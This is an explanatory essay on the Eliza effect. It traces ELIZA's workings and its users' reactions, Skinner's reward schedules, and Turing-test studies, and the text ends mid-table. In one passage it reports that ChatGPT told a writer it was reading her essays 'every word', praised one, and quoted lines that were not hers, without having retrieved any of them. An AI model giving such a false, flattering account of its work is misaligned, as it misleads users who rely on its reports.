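# The Eliza effect and whether AI systems condition their users' behaviour

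## What the Eliza effect is and what counts as conditioning

The Eliza effect is the tendency to read more understanding, feeling or concern into a computer program's words than the program warrants. It is named after ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, which turned users' sentences back into questions, like a psychotherapist. The effect has become more important since companies began building chatbots on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent prose, and offering some of these chatbots as friends or partners.

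Four claims about these systems are easy to confuse: that people attribute minds to them; that people become attached to them; that their responses reinforce some of their users' behaviour, so that users do more of it; and that their makers intend this result or their training optimises for it. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For example, a person can believe that a chatbot has feelings but open it only once a month, and people keep playing slot machines without believing that the machines have minds.

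### Hofstadter's definition and Turkle's

Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.2*, traces the term "Eliza effect" to computer scientists who noticed how often ELIZA's users assumed from a somewhat coherent dialogue that the software must be very complex. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter discussed the illusion in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995), he treated the name as already in common use. Harkness (2017), in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review*, transcribes the passages where Hofstadter gives the best-known definition of the effect, which is people's susceptibility to read "far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers string together. Hofstadter's deliberately trivial example was someone who thinks a cash machine is grateful for a deposit slip because "THANK YOU" appears on its screen.

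Hofstadter was mainly criticising the way researchers wrote about their own programs. One program supposedly made an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. It worked on a short list of assertions such as "Liquid (water)", but had no concept of heat, water or pipes. Its terms were English words only in form, and readers supplied their meaning. Hofstadter thought that sophisticated readers made this mistake all the time, and that AI researchers benefited from it.

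Sherry Turkle, who taught courses with Weizenbaum at MIT in the 1970s, uses the term more broadly. Boing Boing's *Eliza* (2011) credits her with coining it and gives her definition as a tendency to project feelings onto objects and "to treat things as though they were people". Turkle's *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007) applies it to students who confided in ELIZA without expecting it to understand them. She argued that their trust in the program reflected a lack of trust in the people who would have understood.

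The difference between the two uses matters once a person learns how the program works. A false belief of the kind Hofstadter describes should then fade, but the person may still treat the program as a person. Turkle and her colleagues found this when they introduced thirty children to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. The robot's principal developer spent about half an hour showing each child how it worked, down to the instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes the children were again competing for its attention.

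Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define the Eliza effect as users reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. This definition keeps Hofstadter's standard but widens its scope. They class the effect as a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental states or traits to something that is not human. A user who talks to a program as if writing in a diary is not overestimating it in this way. Turkle at first understood her students' conversations like this, but later wondered whether she had underestimated their connection to the program. Freire and colleagues also separate the user's interpretation from design choices that invite it, such as names, voices and first-person speech. Turkle's recent criticism is of the design. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes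 her as calling it "a deception" whenever a program says "I".

### Competence, experience and concern

Whether a user has read too much into a program depends on what the user believes about it. A user might believe that a chatbot can do the task, that it has inner experience, or that it cares what happens to them. The distinction hardly mattered with ELIZA, since all three beliefs went too far, but it matters a great deal with present systems.

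Users are often right to credit a current language model with competence, but this depends on the ability in question and sometimes on the occasion. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes a success and a failure from 2025. The journalist Ezra Klein asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It returned almost a dozen, all of them real, and he used one. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its replies included a promise to read them, praise for one as "a stunning piece" and later an assurance that it was reading "every word". It had retrieved none of the essays, and the lines it quoted were not hers. A language model can produce a serviceable assessment of an essay that a user pastes in, but it was a mistake to believe that ChatGPT had assessed these.

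Better performance does not make the Eliza effect go away. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of an agent behind the words soon disappears with ELIZA but survives with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that consistent performance does not show that users are justified in attributing agency to the system, and could strengthen the effect. A correct answer gives a user some reason to trust the program's next answer, but it is not evidence that the program enjoyed helping.

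*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates the probability that a system is conscious under several rival theoretical stances. For ELIZA, the estimate started at one in six and fell to 0.03 or lower under every stance. By contrast, scientists still disagree about whether current AI systems have any consciousness, as Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) note in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. If a user today believes that an AI system is conscious, it is therefore easier to show that the user is overconfident than that the belief is false.

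Most users themselves distinguish between a chatbot's intelligence and its capacity for feeling. In mid-2024 Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for twenty mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. States of intelligence, such as planning and memory, averaged 59, and states of experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12. Asked directly about consciousness, 43% chose the lowest possible rating. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found the same ordering among 470 people, whose ratings averaged 4.60 out of 7 for cognitive capacities and 1.75 for emotional ones. These averages give little support to the idea that the typical user believes a chatbot has feelings, although a minority gave high ratings.

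The ratings also vary with how language models are described. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video of under five minutes that presented the models as companions. These participants rated the models' emotional capacities at 2.15 on average, compared with 1.62 in the other groups, and their ratings of cognitive capacities were higher by a similar amount. A second study nine months later, with 604 people, replicated the result.

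The qualities people attribute to an AI correlate with how they respond to it. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to compare the populations of pairs of countries, then offered them advice that was labelled as ChatGPT's but came from earlier participants' answers. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took the advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, so it can't show that they caused the differences.

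The twenty states did not include concern for the user, which is the state that companion chatbots most invite users to attribute to them. Turkle concluded that ELIZA did not care about the people who confided in it. Concern in a current system could mean a feeling, which brings back the dispute about inner experience, or a dependable tendency to act for the user's good, which a system could have without feeling anything. That tendency depends on how developers train and deploy the system, and warm wording is poor evidence of it. ChatGPT, for example, praised Guinzburg's essay without having read it.

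### Operant conditioning

Conditioning concerns behaviour and requires no belief about minds. Operant conditioning is a lasting change in how often someone does something, caused by the consequences of doing it. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. In classical conditioning, a signal that regularly precedes an event comes to trigger a reflex by itself, as when a dog salivates at a bell that has regularly been rung before food. The dog doesn't have to do anything to get the food, whereas in operant conditioning the reward depends on the behaviour.

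The psychologist B. F. Skinner described the standard demonstration of conditioning in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957). A hungry pigeon in a closed box pecks a plastic disc, which closes a circuit that brings a tray of grain within reach for about four seconds. A single delivery of grain makes the pigeon peck more often. When the experimenter disconnects the tray, the rate of pecking falls back to its original level or below it, a decline called extinction.

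Few actions in ordinary life pay off every time, and much depends on the rule that fixes when they do, the reward schedule. An interval schedule rewards the first response after some time has passed; a ratio schedule counts responses. Either can be fixed or variable. OpenStax's *6.3 Operant Conditioning*, a textbook chapter, pairs each combination with a typical result and an everyday example:

| Schedule | When the reward comes | Typical behaviour | Example |
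|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | After a set time | Moderate rate, with pauses after each reward | Pain relief on a doctor's timer |
| Variable interval | After a varying time | Moderate and steady rate | Checking Facebook |
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of responses | High rate, with pauses after each reward | Piecework |
| Variable ratio | After a varying number of responses | High and steady rate | Gambling |

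Skinner called the variable-ratio schedule the heart of all gambling devices, and reported that animals will keep responding at a net loss. Responding also continues longer after intermittent reward than after reward for every response. After prolonged training on a variable ratio, he could still record the behaviour gradually dying away six years later. Another textbook text, Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement*, ranks the variable ratio as the schedule most resistant to extinction. Unpredictability does not fully explain this persistence, because Skinner's most striking figure, 73,000 pecks in the first four and a half hours without food, came from a bird that had worked on a fixed ratio of 900 pecks per reward.

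The evidence from animals is extensive. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) covered fifteen schedules, with over 70,000 recorded hours and about a quarter of a billion responses, mostly from pigeons. Ferster and Skinner used no statistics and judged by eye when a bird's performance had settled, which they could do because the effects were so large. It is less clear how far the results carry over from a hungry bird with one disc to peck to a well-fed adult with a telephone and many other things to do.

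A short formula, often called the delta rule, expresses the basic idea of learning from reward. Let V be the value that a learner expects from an action, r the reward that follows on a given trial, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each trial

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the gap between what came and what the learner expected, and V moves a fraction α of the way across it. Suppose that α = 0.2, that V starts at 0, and that the action pays 1 on three trials and then nothing on two:

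| Trial | V before | r | r − V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.360 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0 | −0.488 | 0.390 |
| 5 | 0.390 | 0 | −0.390 | 0.312 |

The expectation grows by less on each trial as it approaches the reward. Once the reward stops, each trial reduces the remaining expectation by a fifth, which is a simple example of extinction.

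However, the formula wrongly predicts how long an action persists once rewards stop. V approaches 1 for an action that is rewarded every time, but stays around 0.25 for one rewarded one time in four. Without reward, both values fall by a fifth per trial, so the intermittently rewarded action should be weaker throughout. Skinner found that it persists longer. A likely reason is that an animal used to long unrewarded runs takes longer to detect that the reward has gone for good, and V alone does not record such runs.

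### What would show that a chatbot conditions its users

To show that a chatbot conditions its users, a researcher would have to find that some reward depends on what the user does, that changing this dependence changes the behaviour, and that the change lasts for a time after the reward ends. Heavy use alone does not show conditioning.

Skinner gives a clear example of changing what a reward depends on. He and Ferster started with pigeons that pecked steadily for grain delivered at irregular intervals, then rewarded only pecks that followed a pause of a few seconds. The pecking rate dropped immediately. It rose when they rewarded only pecks within rapid bursts.

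An experimenter must also show that behaviour changes because the reward depends on it, and not merely because of the amount of reward. Catania, Matthews and colleagues (1977), in *Yoked variable-ratio and variable-interval responding in pigeons*, worked with pairs of birds. One bird earned food after a varying number of pecks. Its partner earned food with the first peck after an interval matched to the time between the first bird's rewards. Because the timing of food was matched, a difference in pecking points to the rule for earning it. A stricter version for chatbots would give two groups of users equal praise, one group only when they disclose something personal and the other at matched moments whatever they do. If both groups then disclosed equally often, the praise might please them, but it would not be conditioning disclosure. If the groups differed, the experimenter would stop the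 praise and see whether the difference persisted.

Such a test has to account for more ordinary explanations of heavy use, most obviously that the system is useful. Klein had good reason to go back to a program that found him a camp. But in Skinner's wide sense, the camp itself reinforces asking, so every good tool conditions its users and the charge that AI systems do so is uninteresting. The claim worth testing is that what the system adds to the answer, such as praise or affection, conditions users. An experimenter can isolate this effect by varying the warmth and holding the quality of the answers constant.

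People may also return to chatbots because they enjoy them. People reread novels without anyone scheduling their rewards, and how much they enjoy something can differ from how strongly they are driven to seek it again. Some people may use chatbots heavily because they were already lonely or keen on the technology. Turkle describes another such group, people who find psychotherapists silent or disrespectful and may prefer a computer. A single survey in which heavy users are lonelier cannot show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to use chatbots more or less, at least for the kind of people who volunteer.

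### Praise from software as a reinforcer

One hypothesis linking the Eliza effect to conditioning is that praise or affection from software can act as a social reinforcer if the user responds to it as coming from someone. OpenStax classes praise between people as a secondary reinforcer, which has no value of its own and becomes reinforcing through its link with something else, in this case affection. People learn that link from other people, and it may or may not carry over to praise from a program.

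Skinner's article describes an experiment in which Norman Guttman and his colleagues at Duke University trained pigeons to peck at a disc lit with one colour, then tested them with others. Changing the wavelength by only ten millionths of a millimetre considerably lowered the rate of pecking. Learned responses weaken as the situation changes, so people may respond less strongly to a compliment from a chatbot than to the same words from a friend. Turkle gives a reason to expect the response to carry over anyway. She writes that a machine that shows interest in people pushes their "Darwinian buttons" and marks itself as fit for a relationship. On her account, this can happen without any pretence that the machine is a person.

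Researchers could test the hypothesis by showing the companion video of Chen and colleagues to a random half of their participants and, within each half, making praise depend on a particular behaviour for some people but not others. If the hypothesis is right, praise that depends on behaviour should change it more among those who saw the video, provided that the video also made them respond to the chatbot more as they would to a person. An equal change in both halves would suggest that praise from software, much like coins from a slot machine, affects behaviour whatever the user thinks is behind it. Correcting people's beliefs about chatbots would then protect them very little. The result is hard to predict, because Colombatto and colleagues found that people who saw more feeling in ChatGPT were, if anything, a little less inclined to take its advice.

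## How ELIZA worked and what is known of its users' reactions

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966 for a computer at MIT that many people shared through remote typewriters. A user typed a statement and pressed the carriage return twice, and the machine typed its reply in capitals. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method in *ELIZA – A Computer Program for the Study of Natural Language Communication*, and hoped this would lower people's opinion of the program. Once people understand how such a program works, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and they move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

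ELIZA was a general program for matching and rearranging text, and it drew its keywords and phrases from a separate file, called a script. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Other scripts were in Welsh and German.

### From a typed sentence to a reply

ELIZA reads the user's text from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about fifty keywords. When the program reaches a comma or full stop, it discards everything after it if it has already found a keyword, and everything before it if it has not, so it never transforms more than a single phrase or sentence.

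When a phrase contains several keywords, the program uses the one with the highest rank. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody". A rule for "I" would produce the dull reply "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum gave "everybody" the higher rank, so the program replies with a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. He theorized that people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a specific person or event in mind. The highest rank in DOCTOR, 50, belongs to "computer" and "machine", and mentioning either prompts questions such as whether computers worry the user.

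Each keyword has a list of decomposition rules, which are templates for splitting the sentence into parts. Each template has its own list of reassembly rules for building a reply. Weizenbaum's example is "It seems that you hate me", with the template

(0 YOU 0 ME)

A zero stands for any number of words, so the template splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule is

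(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The program drops the first part, replaces the 3 with the third part, and prints "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works with any verb, including an invented one. A number above zero in a template matches exactly that many words. The template (0 YOU 1 ME) would also match the original sentence, but it would fail on "It seems you hate and love me", which has three words between the pronouns. When a template fails, the program tries the next on the list, and the last one usually matches any sentence that contains the keyword.

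This example leaves out one step. In the full DOCTOR script the program swaps the pronouns during the first scan, before it tries any template:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As typed | It seems that | you | hate | me |
| After the swap | It seems that | I | hate | you |

The template that matches in practice is therefore (0 I 0 YOU). The program works through a template's reassembly rules in order and starts again after using them all. The first sentence of this form in a session produces "Why do you think I hate you", and the reply in Weizenbaum's example does not appear until the third such sentence.

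This rotation can make the program look more attentive than it is. In Weizenbaum's published sample dialogue, a woman types that her boyfriend says she's depressed, and then that she is unhappy. Both sentences trigger the same template, which matches "you are" followed by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". The program first prints that it is sorry to hear she is depressed, and then prints a question about whether coming here will help her not to be unhappy. These are the first two replies on the template's list, but a reader sees sympathy followed by a thoughtful question.

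If the program finds no keyword, it usually prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or "I am not sure I understand you fully", but sometimes it returns to an earlier statement. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a phrase, the program stores the phrase, reworded in one of four ways that it picks at random. Later, if a sentence has no keyword and an internal counter is in the right state, it prints the oldest stored phrase and deletes it. This produces the most striking line of the sample dialogue. The woman types "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. She had mentioned the boyfriend twelve statements earlier. The reader supplies the link between him and bullying, because the program would have printed the same line after any word that was not a keyword.

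### The therapist's role

DOCTOR imitates the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers, in which the therapist mostly reflects the client's statements back and lets the client lead. Weizenbaum chose it because a psychiatrist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing" about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. The same answer from a travel agent would sound ignorant. Few other roles allow this, though Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* reports that Weizenbaum told a newspaper in 1984 that he might have come up with a bartender if he had thought for ten more minutes.

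Weizenbaum attributed the effect to that assumption of purpose, which preserves the speaker's sense of being heard. The speaker defends this impression by crediting the listener with background knowledge, insight and an ability to reason. He wrote that these are all "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". He thought people also do this with human listeners, sometimes wrongly.

He also expected the illusion to have limits. Speakers can explain away a few odd replies, but when the excuses become too elaborate, they decide that the listener is not as clever as they thought. Users' initial expectations therefore matter. He reported that ELIZA performed best after users were told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. Such an instruction shapes the user's view of the program before it has printed anything, much as a short video did in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

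Weizenbaum admitted that a main objective had so far been to conceal ELIZA's lack of understanding. He thought a useful successor would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that users could correct them. He judged understanding by whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. For example, if a man says he isn't married and later mentions his wife, a listener can infer that he may be widowed or divorced. ELIZA kept almost nothing of what users typed and couldn't infer anything from it.

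### Weizenbaum's reports about users

Weizenbaum describes people's reactions in only one sentence of the 1966 paper, where he writes that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He does not say how many subjects there were, what they had been told beforehand or what finally convinced them. The sentence comes in a paragraph where he proposes experiments, such as testing how far the program's performance could be degraded before users stopped believing they had a human partner. He also asks what design would make such a test rigorous, so he clearly did not think he had already carried one out.

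Weizenbaum's best-known report concerns his secretary. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes the two versions he published. In a 1967 article, he wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew she was talking to a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he used the story to show how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program. He added that very short exposures to it "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

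The story only weakly supports that conclusion. Weizenbaum does not say what she typed, how long she went on or whether she ever used the program again. She may have felt that it understood her, but most people would not want their employer to read what they were typing about private matters, whatever they thought of the machine. In *Machine Down*, Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) credit the sociologist Michael Lynch with another possible explanation, that people may have confided in ELIZA partly because they knew it was a machine and expected it to keep their secrets.

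"Delusional" is also the wrong word for her behaviour as he describes it, because a delusion involves a false belief and by his account she had none about what she was talking to. The story fits Turkle's broad sense of the Eliza effect better than Hofstadter's, which requires the user to overestimate the program.

*A Turing Test Passed*, a document in the Computer History Museum's archive, describes a plainer case of false belief. The story comes from Daniel Bobrow, a computer scientist at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. A vice-president of the firm came in one Saturday morning hoping to use a computer for a demonstration. He found a note on the teletype with instructions for typing messages, and he mistook a version of ELIZA for Bobrow. Unlike the secretary, he did not know he was dealing with a program, so his mistake is some evidence of how well the replies passed for a colleague's,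 but not of how people treat a program they recognise as one.

Later writers have made stronger claims. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes users who still felt intimacy with the program after Weizenbaum explained that it understood nothing. Korducki (2025), in *This 1960s Chatbot Was a Precursor to AI*, writes that users went on crediting it with empathy after learning how rudimentary it was. If this is right, Weizenbaum was wrong to expect that explaining the program would end the illusion. Turkle's observations of children with the robot Cog make the claim plausible. But these accounts were written decades after the events, and Weizenbaum's two versions describe only one individual case, the secretary.

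All of this evidence is anecdotal, and most of it comes from Weizenbaum, who wrote the program. It shows that some people reacted strongly to ELIZA, but not how many did or how long the reaction lasted. It also doesn't show conditioning, because Weizenbaum did not record whether the program's replies made people use it more often or reveal more about themselves. The secretary's quick reaction does suggest that people can want to confide in a program without a long history of reward from it.

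### The recovered program and the edited dialogue

For about fifty years, hardly anyone could check Weizenbaum's account against his program. In 1966 Bernie Cosell, a programmer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, read the paper and wrote his own version in Lisp. His version spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a magazine printed a version in BASIC, which reached owners of home computers. Most people who have tried "ELIZA" have therefore used someone else's version of it, and their reactions are evidence about that version rather than Weizenbaum's program.

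In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version, and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT. Lane, Hay and colleagues describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) how they got it working. They transcribed most of its roughly 2,600 lines by hand, wrote replacements for several missing functions and traced one crash to a single wrong character. On 21 December 2024, ELIZA ran again on a simulation of the original computer. About 96% of the running code matches the printout exactly.

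The restored program differs slightly from the one in the 1966 paper. For example, it cannot abandon one keyword and move to the next, and it crashes if a user types a number. When Lane and colleagues gave it the published script and the woman's lines from the sample dialogue, it reproduced the published replies except in two places, where the script relies on features the program lacks. This is good evidence that the program's side of the dialogue is genuine.

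The code also explains why the program replies to only the first half of one of the woman's sentences. She types that the program isn't very aggressive, "but" she thinks it doesn't want her to notice that. The paper lists only commas and full stops as places where the program cuts a sentence, but Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) found that the code also cuts at the word "but".

The woman's side of the dialogue is less certain. Berry and Ciston compared the published text with earlier versions and with records that Weizenbaum had edited by hand. In a version from March 1965, she hopes to get along with her father, and her mother does not appear. In the published version, that line refers to her mother instead. They think it likely that Weizenbaum drew on several conversations, and they have considered whether the woman was a composite or even an invention. Later writers have often assumed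 that she was the secretary, but Weizenbaum does not say so in his text. The secretary herself was probably real. In August 2024 Berry and Ciston announced that they were highly certain they knew her name, though they had not yet decided whether to publish it.

These discoveries have also changed views of ELIZA's purpose. *Inventing ELIZA* (Ciston, Berry and colleagues, 2026), a book based on archives at MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), presents it as a conversational programming environment, far more sophisticated than earlier accounts suggested. Berry and colleagues count at least five versions between 1965 and 1968. The scripts included a mathematics tutor and a parody of Richard Nixon, and the later versions could run several scripts at once. The code for those later versions is still missing.

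The recovered version has a teaching mode, which the 1966 paper barely mentions. Users can type a plus sign to add or change rules, then return to the conversation. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess, because users could improve its language in this way. People who had just written a reply into the script would have had little reason to mistake it for understanding.

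### Experiments in Boston and Los Angeles

Weizenbaum never carried out the experiments he had proposed, but Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton, of Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, used ELIZA in their own research with a script called YAPYAP. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) summarises their reasoning. In a conversation between two people, each affects the other, which makes it hard to tell where a change began. A program that follows fixed rules holds one side steady, so a researcher can study the other. The three researchers were studying communication in general, not explicitly how people interpret a computer, and they worried that arguments about the machine's intelligence would distract from the program's usefulness for research.

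The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied the methods people use to make sense of one another in everyday life, was interested in that process of interpretation. He worked with the Massachusetts General group while at Harvard in 1967 and 1968. Eisenmann and colleagues reconstruct his unpublished research from his papers.

Garfinkel had already run an experiment that resembled DOCTOR but used no computer. In the late 1950s he invited people to discuss a serious personal problem with a counsellor over a microphone, asking only yes-or-no questions. After each answer they switched off the microphone and recorded their thoughts. The answers were random, but the participants did not know this and heard them as advice. They often said that they knew immediately what the counsellor meant, and when an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to find out. Garfinkel found that participants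 were often more satisfied with random answers.

This experiment supports Weizenbaum's idea of the speaker's contribution more strongly than the secretary's story does, because ELIZA's replies reused the speaker's words, while the answers in the experiment had no connection with the questions. However, the participants believed that they were talking to a human counsellor, so they had good reason to look for meaning in the answers. The experiment does not show that people make the same effort for a partner they know to be a machine.

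Garfinkel thought that ELIZA supplied one half of each exchange and the user supplied the other, by working out what the reply could mean from what had come before. Because the program did not do its share, users had to do more. He thought this effort gave them a greater stake in the conversation and more satisfaction from it, but his evidence does not establish that it had these effects. To test the effect on satisfaction, an experimenter would have to vary how much effort a conversation takes and see whether satisfaction rises with it.

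In 1969 Garfinkel tried to make this hidden work visible by deliberately disrupting conversations with LYRIC, a similar program at UCLA. He typed little more than "Uh" and rows of dots. The program printed that it understood perfectly and prompted him to continue. Several sessions ended with the message "Machine down", which was the kind of breakdown he wanted. His student William Korn typed in the words of a Beatles song. The work stopped after Garfinkel's grant application failed, but fifteen printouts survive. Garfinkel and Korn conducted the trials themselves, so the printouts reveal little about ordinary users.

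Eisenmann and colleagues use this research to argue that ELIZA's users were not deluded. They say people produce the meaning of any conversation together, and they see no reason to call that meaning unreal when one party is a program. This is a fair objection to Weizenbaum's wording. But they also describe users who work out a meaning themselves and then credit it to ELIZA's reply, which is very close to what Hofstadter had in mind. Garfinkel's account therefore explains how people come to overestimate a program, rather than showing that they don't.

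### A study of misinterpretation, or a game

People disagree about what Weizenbaum was trying to do. Shrager argues that he never meant to build a chatbot, and that ELIZA was a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a machine. The paper's title calls it a program for "the study of" communication. An unpublished outline in Weizenbaum's archive describes experiments on how people can feel understood when their partner has grasped only a fragment of what they said. Shrager also points to an article of 1962, *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent*, about a program that played a board game. In it Weizenbaum mocked AI researchers as people who set out to fool observers, and proposed a measure of their success:

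success = share of observers fooled × time until they catch on

Smithsonian magazine gives the opposite account, in which Weizenbaum wanted to demonstrate a technical ability and not to explore how people would react. The 1966 paper partly supports both views. Most of it is about handling text, and the experiments take up one paragraph near the end. The outline is better evidence for Shrager's view because it shows that Weizenbaum had planned research on misunderstanding in some detail, though it doesn't show that this was his purpose from the start. He also wrote in 1976 that the strength of people's reactions had startled him, which suggests that he had expected milder ones.

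In *The Second Self* (1984), which Alibi's *My Old Girlfriend Eliza* quotes, Turkle instead describes people who protected the illusion that ELIZA could respond to them. Wardrip-Fruin also treats the conversations as a kind of play, which goes well as long as users stay within what the program can handle. On this reading, users know what they are dealing with, as a theatre audience does, and help to keep the performance going because they enjoy it or get something from it.

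This explanation fits people who knew the program well, such as Turkle's students and perhaps the secretary. It can't explain Bobrow's vice-president or the subjects who were hard to convince. It also differs from Garfinkel's account, in which people help the program through ordinary conversational habit, without deciding to pretend. Transcripts could help distinguish the two accounts. As they gain experience, users who are playing along should learn to avoid sentences that produce nonsense. Users who follow habit should keep typing as they would to a person until the replies stop making sense. The MIT archive contains many conversations that could be examined this way, although Weizenbaum edited a good number of them by hand.

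### The dispute over automated therapy

The reactions that most alarmed Weizenbaum came from professionals. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who was his friend and former collaborator, wanted to use such software for treatment. Colby later wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Many psychiatrists near MIT urged Weizenbaum to develop ELIZA for treatment too. In an interview that Berry and Ciston quote, he called them "instant converts" and said that the more cautious group at Massachusetts General had helped him hold them off. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of computer terminals, like large telephone booths, where people could talk to an attentive psychotherapist for a few dollars a session.

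Smithsonian magazine reports that Colby believed computer therapy would work well because patients would find it hard to tell from a human therapist. That effect troubled Weizenbaum, who later called computerised psychiatry "an obscene idea" and said that the real break with his colleagues came over the claim that ELIZA had therapeutic value.

*Computer Power and Human Reason* makes two arguments against such uses. The first is that nobody knew how to make computers wise, so people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom. A wise enough computer would meet this objection. The second is that computers ought not to do some tasks, even if they can. Weizenbaum thought therapy by computer was dehumanising and disrespectful to the patient, and a more capable program would not change that. This second argument is part of the book's wider case that human thought cannot be reduced to logical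 functions, which *The Limits of Computation* discusses.

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book and called it "moralistic and incoherent". He accused Weizenbaum of a "more-human-than-thou" attitude, and wrote that using programs as psychotherapists "would be moral if it would cure people". McCarthy judged therapy by its results, while Weizenbaum thought that a patient could get better and still have been wronged. Only McCarthy's standard can be tested by experiment, and the stories about ELIZA's users do not help to test it, because they describe people who wanted to confide in a program but not whether anyone felt better a week later.

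## Why people respond to software as to a person

Kenneth Colby tested PARRY more formally than Weizenbaum tested ELIZA. The program tracked levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which rose and fell with what the interviewer typed and determined how hostile or evasive its next reply was. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients* (Colby et al., 1972) examined whether experts could tell interviews with the program from interviews with real patients. According to History of Information, 33 psychiatrists who read transcripts were right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In a later test, ten psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient over a terminal, for 30 to 60 minutes each, and five identified the program. With so few judges, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 80%.

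PARRY's role helped it, as the therapist's role had helped ELIZA. Psychiatrists expect a paranoid patient to be suspicious, dodge questions and keep returning to the same grievance, so they could read the program's failures as symptoms. Like Bobrow's vice-president, and unlike Weizenbaum's secretary, they also did not know when they were talking to a program. Most controlled experiments since ELIZA concern either people who mistake a program for a person or people who know it is a program and still treat it as a person, and the two responses need different explanations.

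### Turing tests, and people taken for machines

Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game concerns mistaken identity. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about 2000, judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a prediction, not the pass mark many people remember.

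From 1991, human judges tested programs every year in the Loebner Prize. In the first contest, which restricted each conversation to one topic, five of the ten judges mistook the winning program for a person. The program's topic was whimsical conversation, so nonsense hardly counted against it. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), no program ever won the grand prize for passing the test robustly, and the competition ended in 2020.

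The judges also mistook humans for computers. In 1991 three of them classified Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, as a computer, one on the grounds that no human would know so much about him. In the 2003 contest, at the University of Surrey, each of the two hidden humans was rated "definitely a machine" by two judges. Researchers call this the confederate effect, because the hidden humans are known as confederates. It suggests that judges compare what they read with their idea of what a machine can do, rather than simply seeing minds everywhere, and that they err in either direction when that idea is wrong.

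In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) compared three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) with ELIZA as a baseline. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then chose which one was the person. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the person, so 50% means interrogators could not tell the difference.

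In some games the language model received only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, plus some background information. In others Jones and Bergen added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They analysed 1,023 games:

| System | Students | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
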